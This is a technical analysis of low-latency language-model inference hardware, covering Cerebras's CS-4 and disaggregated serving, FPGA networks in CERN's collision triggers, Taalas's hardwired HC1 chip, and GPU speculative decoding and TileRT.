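For the CS-4, Cerebras moved the last stage of power conversion to about half a millimetre from the processor, versus roughly 50 millimetres on ordinary GPU boards. The power lost in a conductor grows with its length and with the square of the current, so shortening the low-voltage, high-current stretch saves power. Cerebras claims this lets it deliver twice as much power to each wafer. The Next Web cites The Register's estimate of 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack, which is consistent with three wafers at about 46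 kilowatts each.

### The CS-4's claimed speeds

Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the CS-3. The Next Web attributes the gain to a faster clock rather than a new design, because arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth both exactly doubled. The number of cores and transistors and the amount of memory stayed the same.

The company also claims speeds up to 30 times those of GPUs, citing gpt-oss-120b, which it ran at more than 4,400 tokens per second per user. A 30-fold lead means that the GPU system in the comparison, which Cerebras did not name, reached only about 147 tokens per second. In the July measurements described earlier, Artificial Analysis found that Fireworks, presumably using GPUs, reached about 755 tokens per second on the same model, which makes Cerebras's lead over that service less than sixfold.

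Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 has up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. Each wafer gets twice the power and does twice the arithmetic, so its peak performance per watt is about the same as the CS-3's. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from using the wafers better, for instance by improving the software or processing prompts on other machines. The chart behind the claim, in the company's longer introduction to the CS-4 (Cerebras, 2026), is partly a projection.

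The same introduction claims more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over ten trillion weights, a figure it labels an extrapolation from internal tests. At 8 bits each, ten trillion weights would fill 228 wafers, or 76 racks, before any conversations are stored. At 1,000 tokens per second, one millisecond is available per token. Passing a token's intermediate results along 228 wafers would take 0.45 milliseconds at 2 microseconds per step, but 1.1 milliseconds at the CS-3's 5 microseconds. The shorter delay is therefore necessary for the claimed speed, but it doesn't prove that the speed can be reached. Based on The Register's power estimate, the 76 racks would draw 9 to 11 megawatts.

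### Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second

The best evidence for Cerebras's speed comes from Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Cerebras in May 2026, using its standard prompt of 10,000 tokens, and VentureBeat (2026) reports that this verification was independent. Cerebras says this is 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU-based cloud and 23 times that of the median service, which implies that they run at about 146 and 43 tokens per second.

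Cerebras lists slower speeds for other models on the same test, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 181 tokens per second and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at around 60. These differences reflect both the hardware and the models themselves, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 are similar in quality, scoring 55.3 and 53.9 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability.

Cerebras also advertises a 29-fold reduction in total response time. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, its service finished in 5.6 seconds, including reading the prompt and reasoning, while Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds. Moonshot's service is a slow competitor, however. The next-fastest GPU cloud would need about 38 seconds if response time scales with decode speed.

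By a rough calculation, memory bandwidth no longer limits the speed much. At 8 bits, a trillion weights fill 23 CS-3 wafers. At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,020 microseconds to pass through them. Reading all the memory on the 23 wafers would take 47 microseconds, and a mixture-of-experts model such as K2.6 reads much less. The 22 steps from wafer to wafer add about 110 microseconds. That leaves more than 800 microseconds for arithmetic, traffic between the cores, software and waiting behind other users' tokens.

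This also helps explain why a huge advantage in bandwidth gives a much smaller advantage in speed. Talpade (2026) states in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that a Cerebras wafer has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB300 GPU. That figure matches the CS-4, and the CS-3 has half as much bandwidth. But GPU services use many GPUs at once, and beyond a certain point synchronisation matters more than memory for them too.

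### GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, would run on Cerebras machines at up to 750 output tokens per second for a small group of customers. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. These speeds are based on the company's own figures, and it gives no typical speed or prompt length for Ultrafast mode.

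OpenAI's earlier fast coding service on Cerebras ran a reduced model called Spark. Cerebras (2026) says the Ultrafast version of Sol, by contrast, has the same weights, precision, context settings and reasoning settings as the Standard version. If so, the two versions differ in hardware but not in quality. In Cerebras's own tests, whole tasks sped up by 5.6 to 6.9 times rather than 14 times.

The model is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, storing some consecutive layers in each wafer's SRAM. This doesn't shorten the total reading time for a single answer, but that is acceptable because each wafer reads its layers in a microsecond or two. The all-reduces that slow down a group of GPUs still happen, but between cores on the same wafer.

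OpenAI did not announce a price for Ultrafast with the preview. Its other prices, in dollars per million tokens, allow an estimate.

| Service for GPT-5.6 Sol | Speed (tokens/s) | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 54 | $4 | $20 |
| Fast | up to about 135 | $8 | $40 |
| Ultrafast | up to 750 | $24 (estimate) | $120 (estimate) |

The Standard prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists Fast at twice those rates and describes them as promotional. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists Fast's speed as up to 2.5 times that of Standard.

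The estimate in the last row assumes that Ultrafast costs six times as much as Standard, the ratio for later models in OpenAI's November 2026 price list. GPT-6 Astra costs $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens in Ultrafast mode, compared with $10 and $50 in Standard mode. For the two GPT-6.2 models, Ultrafast costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The later models may run on different hardware, so their prices are only a guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol would cost.

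Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 tokens and writes 5,000. At these rates, Standard would cost 14 cents and take 93 seconds to write the text, while Ultrafast would cost 84 cents and take 7 seconds. The customer pays 70 cents more to save 86 seconds, which is about $29 per hour saved. That is a good price if a well-paid engineer is waiting for the answer, but a waste of money if the job runs overnight.

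Cerebras has long been criticized for high prices. Activant Capital, an investment firm, wrote in 2026 that Cerebras was still the most expensive provider of gpt-oss-120b after about a year and had no public price for Kimi K2.6. The firm attributes the high prices to the equipment needed to hold a model on wafers. It also objected that OpenAI had given Cerebras only the reduced Spark model and kept its best coding model elsewhere. That objection no longer applied after GPT-5.6 Sol launched.

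### Disaggregated serving, step by step

Disaggregated serving runs prefill on one set of machines and decode on another. The idea predates Cerebras's use of it, and Ma and Patterson note that the two phases often run on different servers. Cerebras connects the two sets of machines with its own software. The following example uses Llama 3 70B with a 10,000-token prompt and a 16-bit KV cache.

1. A routing program receives the request and picks a group of GPUs for prefill. Nvidia's version, Dynamo, takes into account which GPUs already store the KV cache of an earlier part of the conversation, because they need to process only the new text.
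2. The GPUs run prefill on the new text, using an ordinary serving program such as vLLM or SGLang. The resulting KV cache takes up 3.3 GB. Two H100s working at the ideal rate would need about 0.4 seconds.
3. Cerebras's KV Portal software copies the cache to the wafers over an Ethernet network. It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write into another's memory without their main processors copying the data along the way. At the full 1.2 terabits per second of one CS-3, the copy takes 22 milliseconds.
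4. Each wafer stores the keys and values for the layers it runs, so that they lie close to those layers' weights.
5. The wafers run decode, and the cache in their SRAM grows with every token.

The transfer happens once per turn and takes far less time than the prefill before it, so it hardly delays the answer.

Long conversations cause a different problem because the cache takes up so much memory. With 128,000 tokens of context, it grows to about 43 GB. Copying it over one link takes a tolerable 0.3 seconds, but storing it for a single user fills almost all of a wafer's memory. The GPUs in step 2 have HBM for such caches, and Dynamo can move them to cheaper storage between turns, but the wafers need the cache in their own memory while they generate text.

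### AMD, Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon (2026) announced the first of these combinations in March, with its own Trainium chips for prefill and CS-3s for decode. In July, AMD and Cerebras (2026) announced that AMD's Helios racks would take over processing the prompts, and said they expected up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. According to Barchart's *CBRS Stock Alert* (2026), a partly automated market report, the comparison is with Cerebras machines alone and is based on the companies' internal modelling of a trillion-weight model.

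In November Cerebras reported an actual measurement. Talpade writes that AMD GPUs and CS-3s together delivered five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3s alone, without slowing token generation. The data comes from a public service for gpt-oss-120b on 14 November and covers about four hours before and after the change. A test with real customers is better than a simulation, but Cerebras did the measuring, on one model with about an eighth as many weights as the model behind July's forecast. Generation speed also excludes the time users wait for the first token, which now includes prefill on a GPU and the transfer.

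The size of the gain shows that the old arrangement suited the wafers poorly. If the whole gain came from time the wafers no longer spend on prompts, they must previously have spent at least 80% of their time processing them. This is plausible for coding agents, which send long prompts and often get short answers. Part of the gain might instead come from memory, since a wafer that doesn't process prompts has more room for other users' caches.

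Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration on 1 December 2026. Racks of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs process the prompts, CS-3s generate the answers, and Dynamo coordinates them. KV Portal runs on the GPUs and sends the cache to the wafers. The companies planned to offer the service through Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year, and customers had begun to install it in their own data centres. The companies intend to add Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

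Cerebras and Nvidia promise higher throughput per megawatt but give no figure. International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Soars as Nvidia Partnership to Speed Up AI Agents* reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms or any minimum purchases.

Nvidia already sells its own fast decoder, the Groq 3 LPX, and now also supports Cerebras's competing one. In both cases, Nvidia's GPUs read the prompts. By accepting this arrangement, Cerebras in effect admits that its wafer is poorly suited to that work. The wafer's arithmetic takes up too much silicon and power to use on prompts. High per-user speed and high aggregate throughput call for different hardware, so an operator who wants both at a reasonable cost has to buy two kinds.

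The joint design also has a commercial advantage, since buyers risk less than they would with wafers alone. Most data centres already have Nvidia GPUs and staff who know how to program them, and operators can switch those GPUs to other work when demand for fast answers drops. CNA's *Cerebras shares surge on Nvidia tie-up to speed up AI agents* describes the target as the premium end of the market, which suggests that neither company expects the combination to replace ordinary GPU service.

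### Does on-chip memory suffice?

Ma and Patterson argue that SRAM alone is not enough. They say an SRAM-only design was plausible when Cerebras and Groq started about a decade ago, but that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong evidence against the most literal version of this claim. A model that doesn't fit on one wafer can run on many and stay fast because the delays between wafers are short. Cerebras describes Sol as running entirely from the wafers' SRAM. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, also changed their minds. Until about six months before they wrote, they considered the wafer's technical weaknesses too hard to cover up. They now think the market overlooked its speed for years in favor of total throughput, and they cite OpenAI's deal with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing capacity.

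The objection is much stronger as an argument about cost. Four Rubin GPUs have enough memory for a trillion weights at 8 bits, while Cerebras needs 23 wafers, which together draw about half a megawatt. Cerebras can recover the expense only by serving many users at once or charging a lot for speed, and each additional user needs memory for a KV cache. The fivefold gain from adding GPUs also supports Ma and Patterson, because the machines next to the wafers now provide some of the DRAM that the wafers lack.

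The wafer's memory capacity rose only from 40 GB on the WSE-2 to 44 GB on the WSE-3, and the CS-4's wafers still have 44 GB. According to the gentic.news timeline, Cerebras kept the CS-4 on the older 5-nanometre manufacturing process because newer ones barely shrink SRAM. The same limit explains Nvidia's reported plan to use stacked DRAM in its next LPU. As models grow, the number of wafers needed for each model will grow almost in proportion.

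Cerebras and Nvidia are also exploring running attention on GPUs and the feed-forward blocks on wafers, a split that Nvidia already offers for its Groq racks. This would free SRAM for weights but require two trips between machines for every layer. With 80 layers and 2 microseconds per trip, the trips alone would take 0.32 milliseconds per token, limiting speed to about 3,100 tokens per second. At the CS-3's 5 microseconds per trip, the limit would be 1,250 tokens per second.

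## Networks wired into the chip, from particle-collision filters to Taalas's HC1

Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafers keep a model's weights in very fast memory, but they still have to read every weight they use for every token. A designer can remove that step by building each weight into the chip's wiring as its own circuit. Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, run small networks of this kind that reach a decision in 50 nanoseconds. In February 2026 Taalas, a startup in Toronto, applied the same idea to a language model. Its chip can run only that model, but Taalas claims it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, roughly 3,200 times as fast as people read.

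### Forty million collisions a second

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides bunches of protons every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. CMS, one of its two large general-purpose detectors, produces hundreds of terabytes of data per second, far more than anyone can store, so an automatic filter called the trigger selects which collisions to keep.

*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes how the experiment filters collisions in two stages. The first, Level-1, cuts 40 million collisions a second to about 100,000 and has 4 microseconds to decide on each one. The collisions it rejects are lost permanently. The second stage runs more careful software on a farm of processors and keeps about 1,000 collisions a second.

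Four GPUs need more than half of those 4 microseconds for a single small all-reduce, even with the fastest software Shen and colleagues tested. A neural network in Level-1 gets far less than 4 microseconds, because the trigger also has to collect the detector's signals and work out which particles they came from.

Level-1 therefore runs on FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays). An FPGA contains hundreds of thousands of look-up tables, each of which can imitate any simple logic circuit, along with registers, small memory blocks and multipliers. A configuration file sets what each table does and how the parts connect. The configured FPGA behaves like a custom chip, but engineers can reconfigure it later.

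### How hls4ml turns a network into circuitry

Programming an FPGA used to require specialist engineers, who are scarce in physics laboratories. *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (Duarte, Han and colleagues, 2018) introduced hls4ml, a tool that translates a network trained in ordinary software such as PyTorch into code that the FPGA maker's design program can turn into a circuit. The translation takes minutes to hours.

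Their example network has 4,389 parameters and sorts jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and some other particles leave in a detector, into five kinds. Three choices determine the circuit's size and speed.

One is how many weights to keep. Duarte and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unimportant ones towards zero. They then deleted the smallest weights and retrained the rest, removing 3,051 parameters over seven rounds. With the remaining 1,338, the network sorted jets about as well as before. Deleting a weight from a wired network also deletes its multiplier, so the number of multiplier blocks fell from 3,329 to 954.

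Designers can also choose the precision. GPUs support a few fixed number formats, but an FPGA circuit can use any number of bits. The jet network needed about 16 bits per number to match its original accuracy.

The last choice is how often to use each multiplier, which hls4ml calls the reuse factor. Take a layer that connects 64 inputs to 32 outputs and so has 2,048 weights. With a reuse factor of 1, it gets 2,048 multipliers and does all the multiplications at once. With a reuse factor of 4, it gets 512 and uses each one four times. The time for one layer is approximately

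multiplier delay + (R − 1) × interval between uses of a multiplier + activation delay,

where R is the reuse factor and the activation is the simple function that a layer applies to its sums.

At a reuse factor of 1, the design software estimated that the jet network would take 15 clock cycles, or 75 nanoseconds at 200 MHz. Pruning doesn't change this because the number of layers stays the same. A collision arrives every five cycles, but the circuit can accept new data while earlier data is still passing through the later layers. Raising the reuse factor by one adds four cycles to the total and one cycle to the wait before the circuit can accept new data, so the circuit would fall behind at a reuse factor above 5.

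Duarte and colleagues built the weights into the FPGA's logic because reading them, even from the chip's own memory blocks, would take too long for the early stages of an LHC trigger.

### AXOL1TL, a network that looks for odd collisions

AXOL1TL, CMS's best-known network of this kind, flags unusual collisions rather than looking for a particular particle, because new physics may not match anything theorists have predicted. Its inputs are the energies and directions of up to ten jets, four electrons or photons, and four muons, plus a measure of energy that seems to be missing.

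AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input to a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. CMS trains it on collisions recorded without selection. It rebuilds ordinary collisions well and unusual ones badly, so the error can serve as a score for how unusual a collision is.

The rebuilding half would have taken too long, so the first version ran only the compressing half. Training pushes the eight compressed numbers towards zero for typical collisions, so the trigger adds up their squares and flags a collision as unusual if the total is high. CMS published a table giving the size and speed of this network and of CICADA, a companion that works directly on energy readings from one part of the detector.

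| | AXOL1TL | CICADA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,187 | 4,112 |
| Time per collision | 50 ns | 81 ns |
| Clock cycles | 2 | 13 |
| Share of the FPGA's look-up tables | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| Multiplier blocks | 0 | 764 |
| Memory blocks | 0 | 177.5 |

AXOL1TL uses no multiplier blocks. Multiplying by a fixed weight takes only shifts and additions, which the look-up tables can do. For example, five times a number is the number plus four times the number, and multiplying a binary number by four shifts it two places left.

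AXOL1TL has taken data in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger*. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports that the two networks selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, almost 740 million of which would otherwise have been lost. The other four-fifths or so would have passed one of CMS's conventional Level-1 tests anyway.

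These figures show that the networks keep up with the collider, but not yet that they find anything new. CMS is still analysing the data. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes an encouraging sign, which is that known particles such as the Z boson stand out in AXOL1TL's selection although the network was not trained to recognise them. The networks also favour busy, energetic collisions, which conventional tests usually catch already.

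The score shifts when the beam or the detector changes, so CMS has to retrain the networks periodically. It also revises their design. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version, introduced in 2025, scores collisions by rebuilding error instead and, for most simulated new-physics signals, catches more events than the fourth at the same trigger rate. A sixth is in development. ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, now has its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, which selects only 1 collision per second at Level-1 while ATLAS works towards a target of 500. Putting a retrained or redesigned network on an FPGA requires only a new configuration.

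FPGAs are far too small for a language model. At AXOL1TL's density, a whole chip would hold about 50,000 parameters, so Llama 3.1 8B would need about 160,000 chips.

### Llama 3.1 8B in silicon

Taalas's HC1 holds the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024, on a single chip. Taalas fits them by giving up the ability to reconfigure the chip. It lists the HC1 at 53 billion transistors and 815 square millimetres, about the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process that is several years old.

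The weights are stored in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the wiring pattern. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, reports a claim by Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, that a single transistor stores four bits and also performs the multiplication. This may be possible because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. A circuit could calculate all 16 products of an input once, and the wiring at each weight would then select the right one.

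Storing eight billion 3-bit weights in SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit, would take 144 billion transistors. That is nearly three times as many as the whole HC1 has, and it doesn't include the transistors needed for arithmetic.

Taalas calls the HC1's version of Llama 3.1 8B "aggressively quantized", with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and acknowledges that this makes its quality somewhat worse than on GPUs. It attributes the problem to the lack of a standard low-precision format when it began the design, and says its second generation will use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers. Comparisons between the HC1 and a GPU running Llama 3.1 8B are therefore not at equal quality.

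### The claimed 17,000 tokens per second

Taalas measured the HC1's speed in its own laboratory, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each layer gets about 1.8 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward block and everything in between, which is less time than four GPUs need for one all-reduce.

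To generate 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 needs only about 270 trillion operations per second (two per token for each of the model's 8 billion weights), roughly a seventh of the H100's peak at 8 bits. But for a single user, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 420 tokens per second on the same model at 8 bits, which uses less than 1% of that peak.

Published comparisons with Nvidia's hardware vary. *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 is 74 times as fast as the H200, which implies that the GPU generated about 230 tokens per second. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that it is 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs. Taalas measured the Nvidia systems itself. The HC1 is about 46 times as fast as one H200 and 24 times as fast as eight, based on the H200 speeds that Taneja and colleagues measured. It is also about nine times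 as fast as Cerebras, which reached about 1,900 tokens per second on this model, according to *Hardwired*.

*Hardwired* noted about three weeks after the launch that nobody had published an independent test. Taalas did open a demonstration chatbot and offer developers access. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a range of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens per second depending on conditions, without saying who measured it. Even the low end is more than seven times Cerebras's speed, so Taalas would still be ahead if the figures were considerably exaggerated. How useful the model is remains an open question.

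Each HC1 card draws about 200 watts, and ten fit in an air-cooled server that uses 2.5 kilowatts. At full speed, a card would use about 0.012 joules per token.

### A short memory

The KV cache changes with every token, so it can't go into read-only memory. The HC1 keeps it in SRAM on the same chip. Llama 3.1 8B stores

2 × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers = 65,536 numbers

for each token of text. At 8 bits per number, the 2,000 or so tokens in Taalas's test take up about 130 MB, which needs more than six billion transistors.

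The model can handle 128,000 tokens, but that would take 8.4 GB of memory. Even if all 53 billion of the HC1's transistors were used for SRAM, they would hold only about 1.1 GB, enough for one conversation of roughly 17,000 tokens. The chip also needs transistors for weights and arithmetic, so the real limit must be much lower. Taalas says that customers can configure the size of the context window, but the chip's SRAM still limits how large it can be.

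Memory also limits how many people can share the chip. A token passes through one layer at a time, so if each layer has its own circuits, most circuits sit idle while the chip works for a single user. The idle layers could process other users' tokens, as in a pipeline of GPUs, but each extra user needs another cache in the chip's memory. The cache for a long document or a coding agent's history would not fit.

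### What can still change after manufacture

Besides the context window, customers can add adapters through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer's result. For a weight matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, the correction might use two thin matrices of 4,096 × 16, which together hold only 131,000 numbers and fit in SRAM. An adapter can adapt the model to a company's style, a fixed output format or a narrow task, but it won't make an eight-billion-weight model much more capable.

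Any larger change requires a new chip. Taalas speeds up production by designing a nearly complete chip with about 100 layers and changing only two metal layers for each model. CNA's *Chip startup Taalas raises $169 million to help build AI chips* reports that TSMC needs about two months to finish a chip for a particular model, compared with roughly six months for a processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

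| Hardware | What a new model requires | Size of network |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, Groq or Cerebras | loading a new file of weights | up to trillions of weights over many chips |
| FPGA in a collider trigger | a new configuration, after minutes to hours of translation by hls4ml | thousands of weights |
| HC1 | two new metal layers, about two months at the factory | eight billion weights |

### How many chips a large model would need

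The HC1 uses about 100 square millimetres of silicon per billion weights, counting the whole chip, including its SRAM. At that density a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips with a total area of about 102,000 square millimetres. That is a tenth of the area of the 23 Cerebras wafers that such a model fills at 8 bits, although part of the difference comes from Taalas's lower precision.

Each hardwired chip would hold its own share of the weights, though, so a model spread over 125 chips would need 125 different patterns, whereas an operator can load any part of a model onto any GPU. Mixture-of-experts models would leave most of the wired weights idle, as they do on SRAM chips.

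Taalas's own example of a large model is DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, running on 30 chips at 12,000 tokens per second per user. Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard Wires AI Models Into Silicon* presents this as already achieved, while the newsletter article *Taalas HC1* calls it a simulation. A simulation is much more likely, because each chip would have to hold about 22 billion weights, almost three times what the HC1 holds, so the figure must be for a denser chip.

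The speed would also depend on the links between chips. At 12,000 tokens per second, each token has 83 microseconds to pass through 30 chips. If the chips form a simple pipeline, the 29 steps between them must each take less than 2.9 microseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Groq's links are fast enough, but the CS-3's, which take 5 microseconds, would not be.

### Whether a chip can pay off before its model is outdated

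Llama 3.1 8B, the model wired into the HC1, was 19 months old when Taalas launched the chip. The heise article *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator, and Taalas says it chose the model because it was small and openly available. A commercial product would have to start from a newer model, but manufacturing would still take two months, a good part of the few months for which a leading model stays ahead.

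One HC1 running nonstop for a single user at 17,000 tokens per second would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day. Cerebras charged $0.10 per million tokens for this model in February, according to *Taalas HC1*. At that price, the card would earn roughly $147 a day, or $54,000 a year. Bajic says that Taalas spent $30 million on its first product. Earning that back in a year would take about 560 cards running nonstop, not counting the cost of the cards, electricity or staff.

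Most of the $30 million went into a design that Taalas can reuse, so later models should cost much less. But the price of HC1 tokens might fall. *Taalas HC1* puts their cost at three-quarters of a cent per million, and if competition pushed the price down to that level, the same card would bring in only about $4,000 a year.

Hardwired chips look most economical for jobs that need the same small model for years, such as sorting messages, extracting data from forms or transcribing speech. A company that has tested a model thoroughly for such a job may even prefer that it can't change. The chips look least economical for coding and research, where conversations are long and customers move to a better model as soon as one appears.

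### What Taalas has shipped

In February Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in spring 2026 and follow it with a second-generation chip, HC2, by winter. According to CNA, it also planned to build a processor by the end of the year that could run a model as advanced as GPT-5.2. It is unclear whether the reasoning model arrived on time. Taalas has demonstrably delivered only the HC1, the chatbot and developer access.

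On 6 August AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas and combine its technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the price, and still calls the HC1 a "test chip". In October Nexithon Technologies wrote that the deal should close in the fourth quarter if regulators approve it.

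Pairing hardwired chips with GPUs could ease both of the HC1's main problems. An HC1 could run the draft model for speculative decoding while the GPUs run the large one. It could draft five tokens in about 0.3 milliseconds, far less time than most large models need for one pass. An outdated or coarsely rounded draft model would make the system slower, because more of its guesses would fail, but it would not make the answers worse, because the large model rejects bad guesses. However, the draft model would normally have to share the large model's vocabulary, and its short context would still leave out most of a long conversation.

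## Speed against throughput on ordinary GPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño

An operator can make text appear faster on ordinary GPUs by giving each user a bigger share of a GPU, pairing the large model with a small draft model, or replacing the software that runs them. In measurements published in August 2026, giving each user a bigger share raised per-user speed tenfold but cut each GPU's total output about thirtyfold. Better software has reached 340 tokens per second on a model with 744 billion weights. OpenAI claims that its own chip, Jalapeño, raises both speed and throughput.

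### What a tenfold gain in speed costs

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, a public benchmark that times language models on different machines at many batch sizes. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) report that in one configuration, raising per-user speed from roughly 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200. The article's text doesn't name the model or the machine, so the ratio is more useful than the absolute figures.

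If the GPU costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost 14 cents at the slow setting and $4.17 at the fast one. In the ideal case described earlier, where chips exchange results instantly, a tenfold speedup would raise the cost only about threefold.

Small batches greatly reduce a GPU's throughput because they leave its arithmetic units mostly idle. According to *Real-time LLM Inference on Standard GPUs*, a post by the inference software start-up Kog, one request needs one to four operations for every byte the GPU reads, depending on the precision of the weights. Nvidia's H200 can perform roughly 400 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so a single user occupies at most about 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

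Fixed delays add to the waste. A GPU takes as long to start a computation or synchronise with its neighbours for one request as for a hundred. In the earlier batching example, cutting the batch from 256 users to one did not quite double each user's speed. An operator who wants a much larger gain usually has to spread the model over more GPUs as well, and the cost of all those GPUs then falls on one user's tokens.

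### Speculative decoding, step by step

Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic to produce several tokens from one reading of the weights.

1. A small draft model writes a few tokens, one after another. Because it is small, this takes little time.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass. They are already written, so it can treat them like a prompt and calculate side by side what it would have predicted at each position.
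3. The program checks the drafted tokens from left to right. It keeps a token if the large model considers it at least as likely as the draft model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's estimate divided by the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated. If every token passes, the large model's prediction for the next position supplies one more.

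This procedure doesn't change the quality of the text. Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The draft model gives each a 50% chance, while the large model gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%. Half the time the draft is "dog", which the program always keeps. The other half it is "cat", which the program keeps four times out of five, or 40% of the time overall. In the remaining 10% of cases it substitutes "dog". The result is "cat" 40% of the time and "dog" 60%, which matches the large model's probabilities.

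If each drafted token has the same chance *a* of passing, and the draft model writes *k* tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a) tokens.

The 1 is for the token that the large model always supplies, and each later term is the chance that the large model accepts every drafted token up to that point. With an 80% acceptance rate and four drafted tokens, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens per pass.

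The speedup is smaller than that because drafting takes time too. If each draft step takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, four steps make every round 40% longer, so 3.4 tokens per pass produce text only 2.4 times as fast. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, assuming the large model checks a whole draft as quickly as it would process one token.

| Drafted tokens accepted | Tokens per pass, 4 drafted | Speedup, 4 drafted | Tokens per pass, 8 drafted | Speedup, 8 drafted |
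|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.9× | 1.25 | 0.7× |
| 50% | 1.94 | 1.4× | 2.00 | 1.1× |
| 80% | 3.36 | 2.4× | 4.33 | 2.4× |
| 95% | 4.52 | 3.2× | 7.40 | 4.1× |

At 20% acceptance, the method makes the model slower than it would be without a draft. Acceptance is low when the text is hard to predict or the draft model differs too much from the large one. Longer drafts help only when the large model accepts most of the tokens.

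The method also fails to help on a full GPU. With 80% acceptance and four drafted tokens, the large model does the arithmetic for five positions and keeps 3.4 on average, so about a third of its work is wasted. This doesn't matter when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but with hundreds of users on the GPU, the wasted work takes capacity away from them. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less even in small batches, because the drafted tokens pass through different experts and the GPU has to read more weights per pass.

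Developers have made drafting faster in two ways. In multi-token prediction, they train a small drafting module along with the large model. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a version in which seven quick draft steps and one pass through the large model produce up to eight tokens. DFlash, a newer method, fills in a whole block of blank tokens in one step, so a longer draft takes hardly any more time.

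### TileRT, which runs the whole model as one program

Memory bandwidth should allow GPUs to generate text much faster than they do. A server with eight B200s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell, can read 64 TB per second from memory. GLM-5, a mixture of experts with 744 billion weights, has to read about 42 GB of them for each token at 8 bits, so the ceiling for one user is about 1,500 tokens per second. In the InferenceX benchmark, the fastest 8-bit result on conventional software for the model's successor, GLM-5.1, was 114 tokens per second, with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

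Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to delays inside the GPU. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, launched one after another. Each launch takes time, each kernel waits for the one before it, and many kernels write their results to HBM, from which the next kernel reads them back. Nvidia's software can record a sequence of launches and replay it with one command, but the kernels remain separate and the on-chip memory still empties between them.

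TileRT, a program for running language models on Nvidia GPUs, uses a single kernel that starts once and keeps running for the whole answer. It cuts the work into small tiles. While some groups of GPU threads do the arithmetic for the current tile, others fetch data for the next one and others exchange results with neighbouring GPUs, so less work has to wait. Intermediate results stay in on-chip memory where possible. TileRT also gives whole GPUs different jobs. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one of the eight GPUs selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and the other seven do the attention arithmetic.

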